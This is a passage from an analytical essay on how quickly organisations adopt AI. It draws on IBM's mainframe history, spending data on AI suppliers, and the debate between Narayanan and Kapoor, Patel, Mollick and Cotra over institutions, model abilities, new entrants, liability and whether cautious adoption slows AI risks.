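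Insurance claims are harder because a wrong decision may come to light only months later, perhaps in court, and some of the information the AI needs may be in paper files or an experienced adjuster's memory. Appel and colleagues found that AI needs the right background information to do complex tasks, and they think some firms may need to do expensive work on their data before they can use AI for such tasks.

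Customer service is the first department outside engineering to account for much of the spending. Its share rose from 0.8 per cent in June 2026 to 13.3 per cent in October, probably because companies were setting up chatbots. A little of the rise came from engineering teams spending less than in the summer. Kharazian does not expect customer service to bring AI companies as much money as programming, because cheaper models may do the work well enough.

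### Which supplier is the safe choice

Copilot, the assistant that Microsoft sells with its office software, is probably the closest thing to a safe choice in business AI. *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose* (Webster, 2026) reports a survey in which Copilot led among the AI tools that employers gave their staff, but the ranking changed completely when workers could choose for themselves. We would expect this if employers were buying from the supplier nobody would question.

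But employers also have reasons for choosing a chatbot that an individual worker does not. For *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*, Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) interviewed a technology director at an environmental charity who preferred Copilot because the charity's data would stay in the Microsoft system where it already kept its files. A director with no fear of blame could reasonably make the same choice.

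Customers complained about Copilot even though it was the safe choice. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, recounts that in the summer of 2025 they were calling it buggy and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Copilot depended on OpenAI's models at the time. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, proposed paying Anthropic for its models as well, which he says was "heresy" then. Copilot now sends each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft.

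A cautious company can therefore keep buying from Microsoft and still get an entrant's technology, much as IBM's customers did when they bought the first IBM PC.

Among companies that buy directly from AI developers, the leading supplier has already changed. OpenAI was well ahead for most of 2023 to 2025. According to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), Anthropic overtook it among Ramp's customers in May 2026, when 41 per cent paid Anthropic and 39 per cent paid OpenAI. In October the shares were 44.8 per cent for Anthropic and 40.6 per cent for OpenAI. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, had 6.3 per cent, up 2.2 percentage points in a month.

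Many of these companies pay more than one supplier. Only 56.8 per cent paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 per cent, or about half of the paying companies, must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8). Both suppliers' shares rose between May and October, so companies were adding suppliers more often than dropping them.

A bank in 1970 could not easily have split its accounts between an IBM mainframe and a Honeywell to test them, but a company with two AI accounts can send the same contract to both and compare the answers within hours. Begeek describes these customers as quick to change models when performance or price changes. Switching may become harder once companies have built agents and procedures around one supplier's tools, but so far the difficulty has not kept buyers from trying a competitor.

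However, Ramp's figures are a weak test of the safe-vendor norm because they leave out AI that comes as part of other software, which probably includes much of what companies buy from Microsoft. The most cautious buyers may get AI only that way, so they would not show up among OpenAI's or Anthropic's customers.

### Caution inside organisations

Ali and colleagues give the most detailed account of organisational caution. Between March and May 2025 they interviewed 15 AI specialists and technology leaders, of whom 11 worked in environmental organisations, three in humanitarian work and one in development. Their organisations used AI mostly for routine work such as reports, newsletters and meeting summaries, and kept people in charge of decisions that could hurt somebody.

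Eight participants described inertia and attributed it to general caution, uneven technical skills and slow approval procedures. Some traced the caution to earlier digital projects that had failed. The researchers conclude that the inertia worked as a way of managing risk. Other refusals were deliberate. One organisation kept AI out of recruitment because of bias and privacy concerns, and a participant from another worried that an automated analysis would overlook vulnerable people. These concerns were mainly about harm to the people the organisations serve, and the participants said little about their own careers.

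Participants whose job is to promote AI may see inertia in colleagues who have good reasons to wait. As with the saying about IBM, the accounts of caution come mostly from people who are not accused of it. The interviews also took place more than a year ago, when AI models were much less capable.

Larger studies also point to organisational obstacles, though not specifically to fear. Costa lists several, including one by the research institute RAND, which interviewed 65 experts in 2024 and concluded that most AI projects never reach production, largely for organisational reasons. He explains such failures by dividing a project into six stages, from choosing a model to producing a measurable benefit. If 60 per cent of the projects that reach each stage pass it, only about 5 per cent pass all six (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047), which matches the estimate from MIT. But the 60 per cent rate is only illustrative.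 At 80 per cent per stage, 26 per cent of projects would succeed, so the match does not show that the explanation is right.

Some caution may also benefit everyone. Yu and colleagues cite a model by Acemoglu and Lensman in which firms should adopt a powerful technology slowly while nobody knows how much damage it might do, then speed up as years pass without a disaster.

### Whether it is safer to buy or to wait

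In models of career risk, the safe choice for a manager is whatever most other managers are doing. At least in large companies, that now seems to be buying ordinary AI accounts. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations that use AI, so a manager who buys it will have made the same choice as many others if the results disappoint, while one who refuses may have to explain why. Consultants add to the pressure. Costa, who works for the IT services company HCLTech, calls patience "the most expensive option available", and companies like his earn money when customers stop waiting.

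Executives' answers are consistent with this. Most report no effect from AI in three years, yet their firms keep using it. They may be protecting themselves, but they may also sensibly expect better models and want their staff to have practice before those arrive.

Waiting to use AI still looks safer for decisions that could do serious harm. A manager who lets AI reject insurance claims can point to fewer competitors doing the same if it goes wrong, and the mistakes could end up in the newspapers.

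A pilot project suits a manager who faces both pressures. It shows the board that the company is doing something about AI, and little depends on the outcome. This could be one reason so many banks make only limited use of AI, though a bank that simply wanted evidence before going further would do the same.

Seeing whether organisations expand successful pilots would help to distinguish these motives. A bank that was waiting for evidence should expand the project once it has some, but a manager who only wanted to be seen trying has no reason to. Two participants in the interviews by Ali and colleagues described promising pilots that stalled in review or procurement. Better evidence was not enough in these cases, though slow paperwork could explain the delays as well as fear could.

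## What the IBM case implies for forecasts of AI adoption

The argument's last premise is that AI adoption will resemble what happened with IBM. IBM's customers cut their mainframe orders within about five years, but many took decades to switch the machines off, and some still run them. A forecaster who expects AI to follow the same course has to choose between these speeds, and the choice depends on what is holding organisations back.

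A forecast of AI adoption combines an estimate of when AI will be able to do a kind of work with an estimate of how long organisations will then take to use it. IBM's history is evidence only about the second. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten combined the two and got a one-in-sixteen chance that AI would replace half of knowledge workers' positions by 2030. Multiplying a one-in-four chance of capable AI by a one-in-four chance of quick adoption would give that result. But multiplying them is valid only if the chance of quick adoption assumes that capable AI already exists. That chance could be higher than today's adoption suggests, because an AI that can do a whole job may also be easier to put to work.

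### Institutions that change slowly

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor published an essay called *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but gradually. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, divides the process into four stages:

1. Researchers develop a capability, such as a large language model.
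2. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor.
3. Early adopters learn what they can do with it.
4. Organisations, laws and habits adapt.

Better models speed up the early stages but not necessarily the last one. Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems caused by not modernising it have become obvious.

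They also distinguish having access to a capability from using it for something important. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

Another of their examples partly supports the opposite view. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users were using them on any given day. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to such a model automatically, and use rose dramatically. A change to the product was enough to overcome people's habits, so those habits had not been much of an obstacle.

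Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if models improve quickly, so their view is hard to test against new models. They acknowledge that they might be wrong, especially if AI starts to improve itself. Something like that has begun. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. But faster AI research does not speed up other steps in adoption, such as a hospital's legal review.

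### Models that cannot do the job yet

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks the models themselves are the main obstacle to adoption. In mid-2025 he wrote that stodgy management was not why the largest American companies had yet to transform their work with AI. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", an excuse for models that lack the abilities most jobs require.

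Patel describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and has many other small tasks like this one, and training a model separately for each task would take more work than it saved. A human assistant learns these tasks on the job from experience and a colleague's comments, which models could not yet do reliably.

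If models could learn like that, Patel expects companies to adopt them very quickly. He borrows an argument from Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, entrepreneurial immigrants fit into an economy straight away and that an AI with the same abilities could too. Patel argues that an AI would be even easier to hire than a person, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and the company could run another copy of an AI it had already tested. Since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, companies would spend trillions on AI that was as good. AI developers earned far less than that, so he concluded that their models were nowhere near as capable as people.

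The comparison with immigrants doesn't work for every job. A foreign surgeon, however skilled, usually needs a local licence before operating. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of ability, because competition between AI developers can make very useful work cheap.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi objected to the mid-2025 version of the argument. He thought companies could transform their work even with the models of the time, by reorganising it around what those models did well instead of expecting them to fit into a human's job. He pointed out that employers spend years training people, and that hardly any had put that much effort into an AI system.

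Models have improved a great deal since then. In one of the responses Zvi collected, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that AI could not match a human programmer who had three hours for a task. By late 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Companies also spend most heavily on AI for software, as we would expect from Patel's explanation. But Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this too, because software teams have less to reorganise than most departments.

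Use of ChatGPT Enterprise accelerated in early 2026 among both new and old customers, which is better evidence for Patel. Thousands of organisations are unlikely to have reformed themselves in the same few months, but they could all have received a better model.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

In July 2025, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, described a different obstacle in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He drew on the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers often come together almost at random. Companies have more structure than this model suggests, but much of it grew out of negotiations between people, and nobody recorded it properly. An AI system that follows the official procedure may therefore fail because the staff do not work that way.

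A speaker at an IT Revolution event recognised their own company in this description and joked that Mollick had been reading their mail.

Mollick and Patel disagree less than they first appear to. The biologist's knowledge of her laboratory's slides is the sort of thing nobody writes down. A company can write it down, or an AI developer can make a model that picks it up as a new employee would. If companies have to write such knowledge down, adoption may be nearly as slow as the move to client/server computing, but most of that history stops being relevant if models can pick it up themselves.

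Mollick also considered a third possibility, that an AI trained on good results might find its own way to them, without anyone having to map a company's messy processes. His essay takes its title partly from the "bitter lesson", the AI researcher Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with a lot of computing power tend to beat systems built on human expertise. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (Breunig, 2025) describes how Mollick contrasts companies' step-by-step way of building AI agents with the mess of their actual processes.

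An insurer could try this by giving a model thousands of past claims and their outcomes. The model might learn rules that the adjusters never put into words. It might also learn their mistakes, because a wrongly rejected claim looks like a correctly rejected one unless the customer complained.

### Companies that replace the slow ones

One argument is that slow organisations may not get decades to adapt, because new companies that build their work around AI from the start will take their customers. In a passage Willison had quoted by July 2023, Mollick wrote that companies that worked out how to use their more productive staff "should be able to dominate" others. In 2026, on SuperDataScience's *Wharton Prof Ethan Mollick on Why Your AI Strategy Is Already Obsolete*, he worried that American companies had become less willing to experiment in-house and might fall behind.

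The best argument for this view comes from the history of mainframes. New sites had nothing to convert or redesign, so they tended to go straight to client/server computing. An insurer founded in 2026 has the same advantage over one founded in 1926. If it can handle claims at half the cost, it can cut its prices without waiting for anybody else to reorganise.

IBM's fall is weaker support than it seems, however, because IBM was a supplier. The banks and insurers that hesitated over client/server computing were its customers, and the research on mainframe sites does not show that banks that switched faster put them out of business. The closest AI equivalent to IBM's fall would be OpenAI or Microsoft losing its lead to another supplier, which could happen even if no insurer changed how it handles claims.

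An existing company can also try to become AI-first. The chief executive of the software company IgniteTech decided in early 2023 that AI was an "existential" transformation and that his staff were not fully behind it. Fortune (2025) reports that he replaced nearly 80 per cent of them within a year. Few banks could replace that many staff without losing the knowledge of how their own systems work. Shopify took a much gentler approach and hired an intern for every team, so that each had somebody curious about AI who did not threaten the senior engineers (Business Report, 2026).

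### Devices, networks and trials

Companies can use AI on the computers and networks they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this removes a step, but they think it speeds diffusion only slightly.

AI's immediate availability does change how adoption feels. In the 1990s, they recall, people heard about the internet, found computers too expensive, and practised at work or at a friend's house until prices fell. By the time people bought a computer, they had some idea what to do with it. New AI capabilities reach everybody at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. They usually decide not to, but having to decide makes the change feel very fast.

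Trials have also become much cheaper. Mainframe users treated about four-fifths of a large project's cost as unrecoverable. A company can now try an AI model for the price of a month's subscription, so a manager has little to explain if a small trial fails.

Getting approval for an AI tool may take longer than testing it. In August 2026, Goryachev wrote about large companies where the AI team is three people and a shared chat channel, and where a chatbot pilot begun eighteen months earlier had still not cleared legal review. He contrasts them with Mollick's account of an AI developer using its own agents. As a consultant, Goryachev sees only companies that want advice, so his examples may be worse than average.

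Fast progress can be a reason to wait. Suppose an insurer could pay $100,000 to fit a model to its claims work and save $60,000 a year. The insurer gains $80,000 if the fitted model stays useful for three years, but loses $40,000 if a better model makes it obsolete after one. Zvi similarly says that, at the current pace, it makes sense for most companies not to invest heavily in training AI "employees", though he expects the case for doing so to improve quickly whether or not progress stalls. Mainframe customers who bought neither the old technology nor the new one in 1990 were in much the same position. But the insurer can use ordinary AI accounts in the meantime, so it loses less by waiting than they did.

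### Reorganising the work

AI most resembles earlier computing in its need for co-invention. Business Report compares companies that buy advanced AI without changing how people work to British coal mines that introduced longwall machinery. After the Second World War, researchers from the Tavistock Institute in London found that the new method had broken up the small teams miners used to work in, and that output was disappointing. According to Business Report, many companies are making the same mistake with AI and then trying to fix it by buying more technology.

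In Brookings' *AI and Economic Mobility* (2026), Neil Thompson, who leads a research group on the economics of computing at MIT, said that programmers often write code much faster with AI, but that the extra work for colleagues who review it had roughly cancelled out the gain. He also cited research by Kristina McElheran and colleagues on manufacturers, whose productivity fell at first when they adopted AI. Their old processes had been highly efficient, and the changes left them with too much stock until they learned to run the new ones. Economists call this dip and recovery a J-curve. Thompson expected gains to grow as companies learned, but more slowly than technology companies predicted.

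The last few cases can be the hardest to automate. *Fired by AI, Rehired by Reality* (Al Habtoor Research Centre, 2026) describes how IBM's personnel department, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the payments company Klarna automated large amounts of routine work, and argues that the remaining cases carried far more than their share of the legal and financial risk. For example, an insurer's AI might handle 95 of every 100 claims perfectly and save $20 on each, or $1,900 in total. If it also handles the other five, and each has a one-in-ten chance of a mistake that costs $10,000, the expected loss is $5,000. The insurer should automate the 95 and keep an adjuster for the five, which requires a way to tell them apart.

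### Whether AI can do some of the reorganising

AI can do the kind of work that caused much of the delay in the 1990s. It can read a bank's old programs and propose how to replace them, as the COBOL tools show. It can also draft procedures, compare how different branches handle the same request and build software to connect old systems. This is the most important difference between AI and earlier computing, since a new server in 1990 could not do such work.

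Very capable systems might adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, presents this possibility as part of the strongest case for rapid diffusion. If they did, today's slow productivity growth would be a poor guide to what follows.

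Microsoft describes a halfway stage in its reply to Mollick, who had argued in *The Economist* that cautious processes and IT controls were the main thing holding AI back in companies. Microsoft says some of those controls are necessary because an AI agent needs information about who is asking, what they may see and where the data is. It also recommends that companies write "skills", detailed instructions for how they do a particular piece of work, so that the AI has this guidance when it starts a task. Microsoft sells the systems that manage access permissions, so it has an interest in recommending such controls, but an insurer could hardly let an agent read medical records without them.

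AI can probably help write the skills as well. It can interview an adjuster, study how she settled last year's claims and draft the instructions overnight. It is much less able to settle an argument between the claims and legal departments about who should approve a large payment. IBM's divisions had several years and plenty of intelligent people, and they still resolved their dispute over the PC badly. AI could greatly shorten the delay in adoption if most of it comes from programming and paperwork, but may not shorten it by much if it comes from disputes like these.

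### Liability and regulation

IBM's mainframe customers could expect one company to deal with whatever went wrong. By contrast, Thompson said AI developers have so much bargaining power that their contracts often leave the risk with the user. A manager who buys AI in 2026 may therefore have better reasons to be careful than one who leased a mainframe in 1970.

This could change without any improvement in the models. Thompson expects standards for AI to emerge over roughly the next five years, which would reassure the companies that use it and the insurers that cover them. Adoption might then jump in a cautious industry.

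Narayanan also thinks the consequences of an error matter a lot. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, he noted that AI tools for writing research reports were already more useful than shopping agents. A bad paragraph is easy to fix, but a wrong purchase costs money. Even *AI is not normal technology*, which criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for understating AI's importance, treats their point about slow diffusion in safety-critical fields as a good one.

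People may also hold AI to a higher standard than they hold each other. When someone objected that the risk of fines would stop people from letting AI do their taxes, Zvi replied that his accountants, at a prestigious firm, had once forgotten to include his city tax. Human errors are familiar, and a manager can explain them. As long as that is true, a company may wait until AI is much better than its staff, even though it would make fewer mistakes if it switched as soon as AI was slightly better.

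### Capital and customers

The makers of small computers had to sell physical machines before they could grow. AI start-ups can rent computing power and reach customers over the internet, and investors have given some of them enormous sums. These advantages make it easier to start competing with a large firm, but not necessarily to attract its customers.

Technology Magazine (2026) quotes a prediction that companies will mostly get AI from the software supplier they already use. If so, an established supplier such as Microsoft can add an entrant's model to its own product and keep the customer. The magazine also reports that the research firm Gartner projects that companies will cancel 40 per cent of their projects with AI agents by 2027. An entrant that depends on one such project may not survive its cancellation, which would barely affect Microsoft.

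A new insurer faces other obstacles. It needs a licence and money set aside to pay claims, and its customers have to believe that it will still exist when they need to make a claim. It also has no record of the rare cases that cause the largest losses. But many customers can change their home insurer once a year, which is much easier than converting a bank's programs. It is therefore more plausible that entrants will replace slow companies in fields such as translation or website design, where customers can leave easily and a new firm needs little permission to start, than in banking.

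### How long entrants might take to win a market

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on the rate of growth. Suppose AI-first companies hold 1 per cent of a market and everyone else holds 99 per cent, so the ratio between their shares is 1 to 99. If this ratio grows by a constant fraction *g* each year, the entrants reach half the market after

ln 99 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

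If *g* is constant, the entrants' share follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, fastest around the middle, and slowly again as they run out of customers to win.

| Yearly growth in the ratio | Share after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.0% | 40.5 |
| 30% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 12.2% | 17.5 |
| 100% | 2.0% | 7.5% | 91.2% | 6.6 |

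After a year, the two faster cases differ by less than one percentage point, which a survey could easily miss. After ten years, entrants dominate the market in one case and remain a minority in the other.

IBM's history does not show which row a forecaster should use, because its rivals gained on it at very different rates in different markets. In 1986 other companies already made most IBM-compatible PCs. If they had 1 per cent of that market in 1982, an invented but reasonable starting point, the ratio of their share to IBM's more than tripled each year on average. In mainframes, IBM's rivals never overtook it, and the rate over the same period was close to zero. In steel, Nucor's revenue grew from about 0.5 per cent of US Steel's in 1966 to slightly over 100 per cent in 2012, an increase in the ratio of about 12 per cent a year.

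Farmers had to reorganise almost nothing to adopt hybrid corn. In *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify*, Beck describes how it gave American farmers 15 per cent higher yields from the same land, equipment and methods. The first company to sell the seed started in 1926, and by 1945 farmers were planting it on 90 per cent of the Corn Belt. If hybrid corn had a 1 per cent share in 1926 (again an invented figure), its ratio to ordinary corn grew by about 43 per cent a year. Farmers only had to buy different seed, so adoption didn't depend on new competitors replacing them.

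The growth rate may not stay constant either. AI-first insurers might double their ratio every year among young customers who buy online, then stop at 20 per cent of the market because everyone else prefers a broker. Established insurers could also adopt AI once they start losing customers, which would remove the entrants' advantage. An early growth rate of 100 per cent therefore doesn't guarantee that entrants will have half the market in under seven years.

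### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Some future observations would favour one explanation over the others.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions change slowly | AI does a job well in realistic trials, but hospitals and banks take years to use it for that job | Many of them hand over serious decisions within months of a better model |
| Models lack important abilities | Use jumps in many industries soon after models learn on the job, and spending on AI approaches what companies spend on comparable staff | Models learn as well as new employees do, but companies still don't use them |
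| Entrants replace slow companies | AI-first firms gain share every year in several industries, mostly from companies that adopted late | Established companies adopt AI late and keep their customers |

Sarma and colleagues doubt that ordinary adoption statistics will distinguish slow integration from the early part of a J-curve, because both are compatible with the lack of an economy-wide effect so far. Workers' own reports may not help either. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. As Platformer points out, such studies lag far behind the models, and the programmers in that trial mostly used a version of Claude that was already old by the time people were debating the result.

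Narayanan named some evidence that would change his mind. He told Cotra in April 2025 that a general assistant that could reliably send emails and book flights without special preparation would "definitely be a big shift" if it appeared in 2025 or 2026. So would an AI that learned a practical skill mostly in simulations and then did it well in the real world. Agents have since come much closer to meeting his test, especially in software. But adoption figures can't show whether people trust an agent enough to stop checking its work, which is also part of the test.

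Narayanan told Cotra that if AI companies themselves began letting AI lead teams, make purchases and move large sums of money, that would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and an AI developer is the organisation least likely to be held back by unfamiliarity with AI. But the estimate shows that at least one organisation can change how it works within months.

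### Relying on caution as a brake

If cautious organisations adopt AI slowly, they may also give society time to discover its dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor take some comfort from this. They argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it, so hospitals, courts and regulators have many chances to intervene. A doctor who might lose her licence has a strong reason not to leave a diagnosis to a chatbot.

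Cotra objects that the most cautious adopters determine when AI reaches the last job, but not when it first causes serious harm. Criminals don't wait for legal review, and a few reckless companies could cause serious harm even if most are careful. Suppose 100 companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year by deploying AI carelessly. The chance that at least one of them does so that year is about 87 per cent.

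Competition may also weaken caution. Cotra described a future in which people remain chief executives on paper but have to let AI make their decisions, because every competitor does. Narayanan agreed that the world was heading that way, though he expected it to take decades and was not sure it was a safety risk. The research on career risk gives a reason to think the change could come faster, since managers who hold back because others do may adopt AI once the others adopt it.

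Slow adoption by customers doesn't slow an AI developer's own use of its models. Sarma and colleagues write that some researchers worry AI could improve rapidly inside laboratories while the rest of the economy changes slowly, so outsiders would see little of what the newest systems can do. Cotra feared that companies might concentrate on using AI to build better AI and leave most products for later. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believes AI has to learn much of what it needs from real use. But both wanted AI companies to disclose more about how they use their models internally, which Narayanan considered a much lighter measure than restricting the models.
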